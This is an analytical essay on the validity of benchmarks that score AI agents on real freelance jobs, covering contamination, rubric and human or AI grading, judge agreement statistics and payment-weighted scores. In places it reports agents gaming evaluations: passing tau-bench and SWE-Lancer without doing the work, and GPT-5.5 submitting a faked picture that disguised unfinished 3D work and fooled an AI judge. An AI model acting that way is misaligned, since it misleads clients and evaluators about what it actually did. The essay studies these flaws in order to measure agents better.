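RLI's agents can browse the web, so they might find an answer that they never saw in training. To prevent this, Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of the 240 projects private. They report that a web search will not find any of the project descriptions. Some of the roughly 40 projects from outside the ordinary Upwork categories have finished work online, but not in a form that an agent could download and submit as the complete deliverable. The team also blocked the websites that host this work.

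Brand and Burnham point out that blocking is incomplete because archives and other websites may host copies of the same work. They still expect the overall effect to be small, since most of the projects are private and few seem to depend on specific information from the web. The low early scores support this view, because the best agent would probably have completed more than 6 of 240 projects if answers had been easy to find.

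But at that level, just six leaks would have doubled the score. Even a partial leak can help: an agent that finds a picture of the finished design still has to build the 3D model, but it no longer has to come up with the design.

Blocking all web access would prevent agents from doing some jobs properly. One public RLI project is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments, and the client supplied the song as a YouTube link. An agent without internet access could not listen to it. A safer method would be to save the pages a job needs and give the agent only those copies, but this would not suit jobs that involve open-ended research.

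A smaller concern is that the reported scores appear to include the ten public projects, which anyone has been able to study since October 2025. Mazeika and colleagues say that they use the 230 private projects for quantitative evaluation. But Fable 5's score of 15.8 percent corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, and no whole number out of 230 gives that figure. The same is true of Manus's 2.5 percent. The public projects could add about four points at most, and reporting the private projects separately would remove the doubt.

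### Hindsight

A test can become easier with age even if nobody leaks the answers. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent of GDPval's tasks are written from a point in time that has now passed. One asks for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025. An agent that takes the test later can look up what happened, and a newer model's training data may include it.

Even if hindsight decided the result of every such task, it would account for at most about 5 points of GDPval's top score of 74 percent. It could distort comparisons over time more seriously, because a model released a year later would seem better at forecasting when it had only learned the outcome.

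In paid work, how much an agent gains from knowing about later events depends on the kind of job. Some RLI projects are several years old, but knowing what has happened since then helps little in drawing a floor plan. It would help a great deal with market research, and in software it can amount to knowing the answer. For example, GPT-5.2 knows about Django 4.1, which did not exist yet when the programmer working on it wrote the original fix.

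Age can also make a test harder. Two of GDPval's public tasks rely on web pages that are no longer available. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to real websites broke the grading of 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made one leading agent's score in that section 28 points too low. UpBench's task of listing every bank branch on a website has a similar weakness, because the correct list changes whenever a branch closes.

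### Passing without doing the work

Zhu and colleagues describe two conditions that a test of agents should meet. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that a positive result shows the agent completed the task. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and flaws in outcome validity in seven.

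In one of the ten, τ-bench, agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the correct response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that does nothing therefore passes them. Such an agent scored 38 percent on the airline section, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer without resolving a single task. It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed this flaw. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the public repository that accompanies their paper, proposes a fix but does not indicate that OpenAI adopted it. Inspect Evals' documentation, which lists changes up to February 2026, does not mention a fix either.

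The flaw does not show that any published score is false. GPT-4o succeeded on only 8 percent of the coding tasks, so it evidently did not exploit the flaw. A very high score from a newer agent would be harder to interpret, because an agent skilled enough to do the jobs might also be skilled enough to pass without doing them. Before accepting such a score, someone would need to check that the flaw had been fixed or read the record of what the agent did.

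Smaller flaws can also change which agent ranks higher. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which incorrect fixes passed the tests for 5.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. Correcting those results showed that 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

People grade the work in RLI and UpBench, so to pass, an agent would have to satisfy human judges rather than a program, and judges also make mistakes.

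### Do private tests stay private?

Keeping a test private protects only the test-maker's copy. Freelancers sold projects to the RLI team for an average of $41 each, but they and their clients may still have the files. Both can now find other buyers, because AI companies have begun to pay for records of real work.

Some of these purchases closely resemble benchmark collection. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI and Handshake AI asked contractors for real work from past and current jobs. They wanted both the original request and the deliverable, to "train and evaluate" models. An RLI project contains the same pair. OpenAI provided a tool for removing confidential details, but a brief and its deliverable would still be a usable answer key without the client's name.

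Other buyers look for whole archives. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps failed startups shut down, has handled more than 150 sales of code and workplace data, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting. TechSpot reported payments of $10,000 to $100,000 per company when there had been fewer than 100 sales. A startup's archive is a likely place to find the jobs it gave to freelancers, including the messages explaining what it wanted.

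In the largest known sale, Google bought the data of Spirit Airlines out of bankruptcy for $10 million. The data included about 1.9 billion internal emails and 30 million lines of code, according to a court filing cited in SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Google also offered to pay some app developers for their code and "archived projects" while letting them keep all their rights, so a developer could sell the same project elsewhere.

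Some of the companies in this market also make tests. Mercor, which built APEX-Agents, bid against Google for Spirit's data. It supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and in August 2026 it was looking to buy the code, chats and files of failed startups, according to Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026). Scale AI, which helped build RLI, also sells data to AI developers. These companies know how to find professionals and judge their work, which is a good reason to involve them in a benchmark, but their customers want higher scores on it.

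There is no public evidence that any of these sales included a private test project, or that Mercor or Scale AI passed one on. But so much data is being sold that an accidental leak would be hard to detect. The AI developer does not know what is in the private test, and the test-maker does not know what is in the training data. A third party with access to both could search for matching files.

Running the test can also expose a private project. Commercial models usually run on their developers' servers, so each attempt sends the developer the brief and input files, though not the reference deliverable. The terms of service determine whether the developer may keep what it receives.

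A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any of the test projects. Surge AI, another data supplier, uses purchased records to build simulated workplaces where agents practice. An agent that practices on hundreds of freelance design jobs may get better at design, in which case its higher score is accurate. But if it mainly learns patterns specific to one supplier's tasks and graders, its score will rise faster than its usefulness to clients. Nobody outside these companies can yet tell which effect is larger, because none of them has published a comparison of training on real work records with the alternatives.

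New laws may slow the trade in work data. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Washington state bill that would restrict companies from selling their workers' data, even with names removed. But the bill is meant to protect workers' privacy, and a freelancer who chose to sell an old project could still expose a test.

A more reliable defense is to keep collecting new jobs. If a model did much better on the old projects than on equally difficult ones that clients commissioned after its training ended, contamination would be a likely reason. Freelance marketplaces produce suitable jobs every day, and the samples are cheap. At $41 each, the 550 projects that the RLI team collected from freelancers would have cost about $22,500, not counting the cost of cleaning them up and paying people to judge the results.

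## Who decides that the work would have been accepted?

On a freelance marketplace, the client opens the files, asks for any changes, and decides whether to release the payment. An agent that redoes the job years later has no client, so a benchmark needs a stand-in. SWE-Lancer uses automated tests, UpBench uses rubrics, and RLI uses human judges. The Center for AI Safety has also tried an AI judge. Any of these can accept work that the client would have sent back, or reject work that the client would have paid for.

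### Code that passes its tests

Open-source software offers a rare chance to compare a stand-in with the people who make the real decision. A project's maintainers review proposed changes to its code, called pull requests, and decide whether to merge them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has studied how often maintainers would merge code that passes automated tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small first study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, worked on 18 real tasks from two large projects. Its code passed the tests 38 percent of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and found none that they would merge as it stood. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes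 to repair each of those four, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on a typical task.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. They worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted the code or requested changes. METR did not tell them which pull requests came from a model. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. Code that failed the automated tests counted as rejected.

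Maintainers differ in taste and strictness, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR used that figure as the human baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34 percent of its work accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than with automated tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. Roughly half of the code that passed the tests would not have satisfied a maintainer. Some of it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the reported problem.

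METR also converted the results into a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are short, so METR had to extrapolate.

The gap varied a great deal between projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and 43 points for pytest, a testing tool. No single correction could therefore turn a test score into an acceptance rate, even for other open-source projects.

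METR found little sign that the tests rejected valid work. Maintainers reviewed 31 pull requests that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found wrongly rejected work on only one task. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found faulty tasks far more often, but it examined the tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's sample was small and not random, and 1 in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly a fifth, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

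The maintainer study has weaknesses. The reviewers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the human changes, which were already part of the code. If so, the 68 percent is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low. The models had only one attempt, while a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments. METR does not conclude that models cannot write acceptable code, and expects that better prompting could resolve many of the problems.

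The gap could be smaller for SWE-Lancer. Large open-source projects have unusually high standards for documentation and style because hundreds of people work on the same code. A client who hires a freelancer to fix one bug may care only that the bug is gone, though a client would care as much as a maintainer about a fix that breaks something else.

Experienced maintainers approved only 68 percent of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Acceptance depends partly on who reviews the work, in other fields as well as software, so even a perfect stand-in for the client could only estimate how likely the client would be to accept it.

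### A rubric that describes the original answer

A rubric can cover things that are hard to test automatically, such as whether a report includes five recommendations. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying UpBench's rubrics is not the same as client acceptance, because quick, objective checks miss taste, polish and communication. They told the freelancers who wrote the rubrics to make each criterion checkable in at most a minute or two and to avoid subjective words such as "professional" and "high-quality."

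These rules should make grading more consistent, but they can leave out what the client most wanted. In one sample job that Upwork published, the client asked for a fluent native speaker to translate a web page about airport parking into Italian. The rubric's seven criteria cover such things as hyperlinks, file format, layout and a length of 1,675 words, but none covers whether the Italian is accurate or reads naturally. A grader using this rubric could therefore pass a clumsy translation or fail a good one for being in the wrong file format.

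The medical blog post, another of Upwork's samples, has the reverse problem. Its rubric contains requirements that the client's post does not mention.

| | Client's job post | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | To follow "later on" | Obesity |
| Title | None given | "3 Causes of Obesity That Go Beyond How Much You Eat" |
| Length | 500 words | 621 words, "which meets the required 500 words" |
| Doctor | None named | Dr. Lalezari, mentioned three times |

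The client also attached a PDF with detailed requirements, which might account for some of this, but the PDF is unlikely to contain a topic that the client promised to send later. An agent that had only the post could fail even if it wrote an excellent article about asthma.

The odd criterion about 621 words seems to describe a finished article, probably the one the freelancer delivered. Yi and colleagues report that their experts had no access to earlier deliverables, but they also write that rubrics draw on the job post, the attachments and "deliverable context," so the experts may have had some information about the earlier work. If the rubric's author did copy features of the original article, an agent passes by resembling that article, and equally good articles without those features fail.

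It is also unclear whether the agents could see the rubrics. The paper's formal outline of the procedure lists the rubric among the agent's inputs on the first attempt, but the text mentions only the job description, attachments and any earlier submissions. If an agent had the rubric, its score would partly reflect how well it follows a checklist that the original freelancer never had. The blog job would be nearly impossible without the rubric, which gives the title and the doctor's name. But not many of the writing jobs can have been impossible, since Claude Sonnet 4 completed about half of them.

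UpBench counts a job as complete only if the deliverable meets every criterion marked critical or important. (Under the stricter rule in Upwork's public description, it must meet all the criteria.) The result therefore depends on how many criteria the rubric's author wrote. If an agent has probability q of meeting each of k required criteria, and the criteria are independent, it completes the job with probability qᵏ. When q is 90 percent, the agent completes 48 percent of jobs with 7 required criteria but only 21 percent of jobs with 15. In practice the criteria overlap, so the effect is weaker, but a more thorough author still makes a job harder to pass.

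Yi and colleagues thank eight freelancers for the work on 322 jobs, an average of about 40 each, so one strict or lenient grader could also shift the results for a whole category. They did not measure how often two graders would agree about the same deliverable.

### Asking people to imagine a client

RLI's judges have more freedom. After reading the brief and studying the professional's deliverable, they open whichever of the agent's files they need, choose one of the three verdicts and explain it in writing. Mazeika and colleagues compare this to reviewing a scientific paper or a grant application. They asked judges to spend no more than 20 minutes on each comparison, and the average was 11.4 minutes. Judges could be quick because they were told to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable.

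Eleven minutes is enough to notice a corrupt file or a video that lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Such failures were common in 2025, when about 18 percent of the agents' deliverables had file problems and 36 percent were incomplete. Eleven minutes may not be enough to find a wrong dimension in an otherwise convincing floor plan. Mazeika and colleagues expect judging to take longer as the agents improve.

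Judges are told to take the perspective of a "reasonable client" and set aside their personal preferences. Brand and Burnham object that little is known about what helps judges think like a paying customer rather than react to superficial features. The appendix to the RLI paper answers part of this objection. Judges had to go through training videos and documents, which warned them about common faults in AI work, such as unreadable text in images or a house that changes between views. The training also introduced a "zone of acceptable error," meaning that judges were not to penalize the agent for a small flaw if the professional's deliverable had a similar one.

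This training probably made the judges better at finding faults, but it does not show that they accept what clients would accept, because Mazeika and colleagues did not compare the judges' verdicts with decisions by actual clients. The researchers could have asked some of the original clients to review an agent's version of their job, at least where the freelancer was still in touch with them.

The three verdicts also do not cover work that is acceptable but worse than the professional's. A small bakery, for example, might accept a logo that is a little plainer than the professional's. The lowest verdict does not fit work the client would accept, and the other two require work at least as good as the professional's. If judges tend to give such work the lowest verdict, the automation rate is lower than the share of jobs that clients would accept.

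RLI's judges also know which deliverable came from the agent, whereas METR's maintainers did not. Because they know this and have been trained on typical AI faults, they could search the agent's files more suspiciously than the professional's. Some might instead be impressed that a machine had managed the job at all. Removing the labels would reduce this bias, although experienced judges could often still guess which deliverable was the agent's.

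### Why 94 percent agreement is weak evidence

Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions until judges agreed at least 85 percent of the time on a random subset of projects. With the final version, agreement reached 94.4 percent. This is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the work failed, and judges who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they assess the work poorly. A judge who rejected everything without opening a file would have matched the final verdict on 97.5 percent of Manus's projects.

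Suppose two judges each accept a share p of deliverables at random, without looking at them. They agree when both accept or both reject, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 3 percent, they agree 94.2 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the published figure. If p is 10 percent, they agree 82 percent of the time, and if p is 15.8 percent, which is Fable 5's acceptance rate, they agree 73 percent of the time.

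This calculation is only illustrative. RLI's judges did not choose at random, and individual judges may have voted to accept more often than the final scores suggest. But it shows how little 94.4 percent means without the rate at which judges accepted work. Statisticians often correct for chance with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

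Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. With observed agreement of 94.4 percent, kappa would be about 0.04 if judges accepted 3 percent of deliverables and 0.41 if they accepted 5 percent. The published 94.4 percent could therefore mean that judges hardly agree on which deliverables are acceptable, or that they agree moderately well.

The comparisons between agents provide better evidence, because no single answer is nearly always right. Judges decided which of two agents' deliverables was better or called them equal. They agreed 56.9 percent of the time and chose opposite winners 5.9 percent of the time. Judges picking at random among the three answers would agree 33 percent of the time and choose opposite winners 22 percent of the time. RLI's judges evidently perceive real differences in quality, but they often disagree about whether a difference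 is large enough to matter. Deciding whether a nearly finished job is good enough for a client requires a similar judgment.

Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced judges and allowing more time. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, still lists 94.4 percent agreement alongside Fable 5's score. If judges agreed that often about Fable 5's work, kappa would be about 0.79, which is much more impressive than the original result. But the figure is identical to the 2025 one, so it probably describes judgments of the earlier agents. Brand and Burnham note that the number of judges in the later evaluations is not stated.

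### Which mistakes did RLI look for?

Judges can agree and still be wrong. To find wrongly accepted work, the RLI team audited every deliverable that the judges had accepted, which was feasible because there were so few. To find wrongly rejected work, two members of the team judged one randomly chosen comparison from each of 50 projects themselves and found no errors.

Even if 50 comparisons turn up no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 5.8 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − e)⁵⁰, which falls to 5 percent when e is 5.8 percent.

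An error rate of 5.8 percent is a lot for a test with such low scores. Manus failed on 234 projects. If the judges had wrongly rejected 5.8 percent of those, Manus should have had nearly 14 more successes, and its automation rate would have been about 8 percent instead of 2.5 percent. This is the worst case that the check leaves open, not an estimate, and the sample contains no evidence that the judges wrongly rejected anything.

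The team audited every success but searched just 50 comparisons for wrongly rejected work. The audit could only lower scores and the search could only raise them, so any remaining errors are more likely to make the agents look worse than they are.

A random sample is also an inefficient way to find wrongly rejected work, because most of the rejected deliverables in 2025 were obviously bad. The doubtful cases are those where the three judges split two to one. Reviewing all of those would take little time and find more of the mistakes.

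Fable 5 has 202 rejected deliverables, and presumably more of them are close to acceptable than was the case for the first agents. The error check on those first agents does not show how many of Fable 5's rejected deliverables a client would have accepted. Scale AI gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. The 95 percent interval for Fable 5's score is about 12 to 21 percent, counting only the chance variation in which projects are in the test. Judging errors would widen it.

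### An AI judge that was right about the order and wrong about the level

Three judges who each spend 11.4 minutes on each of 240 projects need about 137 hours between them to score a single agent, which is a strong reason to automate the judging. For RLI, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the newer one.

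The developers calibrated the AI judge on four earlier agents, whose combined automation rate was 3.3 percent according to human judges. They adjusted one threshold for all agents and projects until the AI judge accepted about the same share. Then they used it on two newer models that were not part of the calibration.

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
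| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The AI judge's acceptance rates were two to three times as high as the human judges' rates. It accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and the human judges accepted only 15, so the humans must have rejected at least 28 of the 43. For Opus 4.8, they must have rejected at least 25 of the 45 that the AI judge accepted. More than half of the AI judge's acceptances for each model were therefore wrong by the human standard.

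However, the AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings). That result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it comes from only six models. The AI judge also rated GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 nearly equal, while people accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of GPT-5.5's.

GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture shows why the judge was too generous. A judge can discover the fake only by opening the 3D file in suitable software, turning the model around and comparing it with the picture. Current agents are weak at this kind of computer use. An AI judge that cannot operate the software reliably is likely to rely on the picture, which is the best part of the submission.

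Calibration could not prevent this error. Adjusting the threshold made the total number of acceptances match for the earlier agents, but it did not ensure that the judge accepted the right deliverables. When those agents' work looked bad, it usually was. Newer models are better at making unfinished work look finished, which weakens the link between appearance and quality that the threshold depends on.

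The newer models' scaffold may have made this worse. It included an AI critic that reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the model kept revising until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. This improves the work by removing faults that an AI reviewer can detect, so an AI judge that misses the same kinds of faults as the critic would find little to object to. The Center for AI Safety does not test this explanation, which would require running the judge on work the same models produced without the critic.

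In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, an AI judge's scores were on average within a hundredth of a point of the human reviewers' scores. But when researchers tested whether the judge could replace a single expert, it passed on answers written by people and failed on answers written by models. On whether the legal result was correct, its correlation with human scores fell from 0.76 for human answers to 0.62 for model answers. The number of reviewers was small, but the pattern is the same as on RLI. A judge that is accurate on one kind of work can be much less accurate on another, even when the task is unchanged.

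AI judges are easier to defend when they have less to interpret. APEX-Agents has a model check deliverables against a rubric of self-contained facts, which Brand and Burnham consider reasonable because the criteria are relatively objective. This method would not fix an incomplete rubric, such as the one for the Italian translation. OpenAI tried an automated grader for GDPval, where experts compare whole deliverables. According to the Center for AI Safety, that grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI did not consider it a full substitute for them.

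For RLI, an AI judge used as a first filter might still save much of the human effort. People would have had to examine only the 45 deliverables by Opus 4.8 that the AI judge accepted, instead of all 240. This would work only if the judge almost never rejected work that people would accept, and the Center for AI Safety does not report how often that happened. People could estimate this by checking a random sample of the AI judge's rejections. They would have to repeat the check for each new model, because an error rate measured on one model's work may not hold for the next.

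## What does it mean to score an agent by the price of the jobs it completes?

Once judges have decided which deliverables are acceptable, the testers still have to add up the results. The automation rate counts every project once. A payment-weighted score counts each project by its price, so a $1,000 job counts ten times as much as a $100 job. If pᵢ is the price of job i, and cᵢ is 1 when the agent completes it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

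(p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The numerator is the money the agent would have received if clients had paid it the freelancers' fees for the jobs it completed, and the denominator is the total fee for all the jobs. Benchmarks often report only the numerator. Mazeika and colleagues call it "dollars earned," although the agents earned nothing, since the money had gone to freelancers long before the test.

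### RLI's launch results in projects and in dollars

RLI's first round of tests shows how much the two scores can differ. GPT-5 appears twice because the team ran it once from a command line and once on a desktop with a mouse.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
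| GPT-5, command line | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5, computer use | 2 | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Manus comes first in both projects completed and money earned, but its share of the money is less than half its share of the projects. Grok 4 completed five projects and GPT-5 with computer use completed two, yet each earned $858. Gemini 2.5 Pro also completed two projects but earned a quarter as much as GPT-5.

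These gaps depend on very few projects. If Grok 4 had completed one more project of average price ($633), it would have moved from a tie for fourth place in earnings to second. Missing prices add a little more noise, because about 5 percent of the projects have no price, and completing one of them raises an agent's automation rate but not its earnings.

People sometimes report automation rates as if they measured dollars earned. Ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says in its headline that Fable 5 has 2.5 times GPT-5.5's ability to earn money, but 2.5 is the ratio of their automation rates. Scale AI lists dollars earned among RLI's core metrics, but its leaderboard shows only each model's automation rate. The ratio of the two models' earnings may be much higher or lower than 2.5.

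### One project that outweighs a hundred others

The median project in RLI cost $200, but the most expensive cost $22,500, or 15.6 percent of the combined price of all projects. An agent that completed only that project would have an automation rate of 0.4 percent but a payment-weighted score of 15.6 percent.

About 228 projects have prices, and half of them cost $200 or less, so the cheaper 114 cost at most about $22,800 in total. The most expensive project therefore counts for about as much as those 114 combined, and probably more.

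Statisticians describe this loss of information with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted jobs that would give the same precision as the weighted set:

effective sample size = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Here w is the weight of each job, in this case its price. If all the prices are equal, the formula gives n, the number of jobs. If one price is far larger than the rest, the result is close to 1.

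The most expensive project in RLI accounts for 0.156 of the total price. The square of that share is 0.0244, so the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/0.0244, or about 41, whatever the other projects cost. It would be about 36 if the other 227 projects all had the same price, but their prices vary a great deal, so the actual figure is lower.

Mazeika and colleagues have not published the individual prices, but they describe the distribution as roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the prices roughly follow a bell curve. For a log-normal distribution, the effective sample size is about n, the number of projects, divided by the square of the mean-to-median ratio. The ratio here is 633/200, or about 3.16, and its square is about 10. By this estimate, the 228 priced projects are equivalent to about 23 equally weighted ones.

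Suppose an agent has a 16 percent chance of completing any project, whatever its price. If all 240 projects count equally, the 95 percent margin of error on its score is about 5 percentage points. Weighting them by payment reduces the effective sample to 23 and raises the margin to about 15 points, so the agent could score 5 percent or 30 percent by chance. At launch, the agents' shares of the money ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 percent, and those differences are too small to justify ranking them.

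Those results also don't show that the agents could do only cheap work. Manus's six projects cost $287 on average, well below the benchmark's mean of $633. But a few very expensive projects raise that mean, and most projects cost less than it. On the log-normal estimate, six projects picked at random would average under $300 about three times in ten.

SWE-Lancer is less lopsided. Its most expensive task, a $32,000 feature, accounts for 3.2 percent of the $1 million total, if Noever and McKee's figures are right. That task alone would cap the effective sample size at about 980. The spread of the other prices would reduce it further. Because all the tasks come from one company, the effective sample size would be smaller still, but this formula doesn't account for that.

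### What goes into a price

Freelancers on Upwork charge either an hourly rate or a fixed fee. An hourly contract shows how much labor the client bought and at what rate. A fixed fee combines the amount of labor, the scope of the project and the value of the result in one number.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) uses hourly contracts to interpret differences in fixed fees. The researchers, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, compared job posts that involved AI with other posts in the same line of work and the same month. Fixed budgets were about 52 percent higher for the AI-related jobs. Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. The bigger budgets therefore seem to pay mainly for more work, though this evidence is indirect because the fixed-fee and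 hourly jobs are different.

A job's price depends on the freelancer's hourly rate as well as the hours worked. RLI's averages of $633 and 29 hours suggest a typical rate of about $22 an hour, but rates vary widely, partly by where the freelancer lives. *The global polarisation of remote work* (Braesemann, Stephany and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 1.8 million jobs from one of the largest online labor platforms. Freelancers in the United States and the United Kingdom charged more than $30 an hour on average, while those in Bangladesh and the Philippines charged about $6. At those rates, the 60 hours of work on RLI's earbud animations would cost about $360 from a freelancer in Manila and at least $1,800 from one in London. An agent that made the same five clips would be credited with at least five times as much in the second case.

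The example overstates the effect of location, because freelancers in different countries tend to do different kinds of work. Braesemann and colleagues found that pay varied even more between occupations than between countries. Clerical jobs and jobs that relied on speaking paid around $6 to $9 an hour, while jobs that required computer skills paid $16 to $17. Pay was higher in occupations that required more education and lower in those that attracted more applicants per job.

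Some of the best-paid skills are scarce among people but not among machines. Announcers, who record audio for online advertisements, earned high rates because many clients wanted an American accent, which is hard for a person to acquire but as easy for speech software to produce as any other. Paralegals earned the most of any occupation because few freelancers outside the client's country know its legal system, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of American law. In both cases the price reflects how hard it is to find a suitable person, which may have little to do with how hard the job is for an agent.

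Reputation also affects what a freelancer can charge. Braesemann and colleagues describe newcomers who cannot get a first job without reviews, and so undercut everyone else. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which reviews earlier research on online labor markets, reports that even a small gain in reputation at the start of a career can have lasting effects, and that ratings bunch at the top of the scale, which makes them less useful for telling good freelancers from mediocre ones. The same logo might therefore cost $50 from a beginner and $300 from an established designer.

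AI is changing how much a freelancer's reputation affects hiring, although the evidence conflicts on the direction. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings became about 8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired in the fields most exposed to language models. Posted hourly rates became more useful, and demand moved toward cheaper freelancers. But *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of Freelancer.com, found that employers paid more attention to past work on the platform because AI had made cover letters less informative. Either way, a fee from 2021 may differ from what the same job would cost in 2026.

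Prices also depend on bargaining. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) relays freelancers' complaints that clients offer too little for repairing AI-generated work. A client who needs a video by Monday has less bargaining power and may pay extra for the same video. A bounty for finding a security flaw depends partly on how much the company fears the flaw.

RLI's prices have further problems. The professionals reported them from memory or records, and Mazeika and colleagues took the midpoint when someone gave a range. Some of the figures are the professionals' estimates of a fair price for redoing the work rather than actual payments, and the paper does not report how many. The team did not adjust older prices for inflation.

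These errors hardly affect the total for a typical $200 project, but they matter a great deal for the most expensive one. If its $22,500 price were 20 percent too high, the error would be more than twice what Manus earned on the whole benchmark.

### What the work was worth to the client

Even an accurate price does not measure what the client gained. A client normally hires a freelancer only if the work is worth more to them than the fee, and economists call the difference consumer surplus. This surplus can be very large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimated that by early 2026, American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it.

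Two clients might each pay $200 for a logo. One uses it for ten years, and the other closes the business a month later. A payment-weighted score gives both logos the same weight, which is reasonable for measuring what clients spend but misleading for measuring the good an agent could do.

The fee is an even worse guide to the cost of a mistake. Someone might pay a freelancer $50 to check the dimensions on a floor plan, but a missed error could cost thousands of dollars once a wall is built. An agent that fails this job loses $50 in the score, the same as it would for failing to make a $50 party invitation.

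### Are expensive jobs harder for agents?

Payment weighting gives more credit for difficult work only if price rises with difficulty for the agent. The evidence that it does is weak, although people who favor payment weighting often argue that it gives difficult work more credit.

Price rises with the time a job takes a person. Mazeika and colleagues report a correlation of 0.785 between price and hours when both are on logarithmic scales, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Brand and Burnham take the link between pay and hours as a sign that the self-reported hours are fairly realistic, but the same person usually supplied both numbers, so the link doesn't independently confirm the hours. A freelancer who remembered the fee but not the hours might have calculated the hours by dividing the fee by their usual rate.

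Even at face value, a correlation of 0.785 means that hours account for only about 62 percent (0.785 squared) of the variation in the logarithm of price. Under the log-normal estimate of the overall spread, about a third of projects would cost either more than 2.6 times what their hours predict or less than 1/2.6 of it. Among RLI's ten public projects, for example, the apartment design is the most expensive and took 22 hours, while the cheaper earbuds project took 60.

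The bigger problem is that agents do about as well on RLI's long projects as on its short ones. METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, depends on longer tasks being harder. To find it, researchers plot the model's success rate against how long the tasks take people, fit a falling curve and read off the point where it crosses 50 percent.

The Center for AI Safety concluded that this method does not work on RLI. A flat line at 16 percent never crosses 50 percent, so it gives no time horizon. A rising line would cross 50 percent in the wrong direction, making the model appear able to do only jobs *longer* than a certain length.

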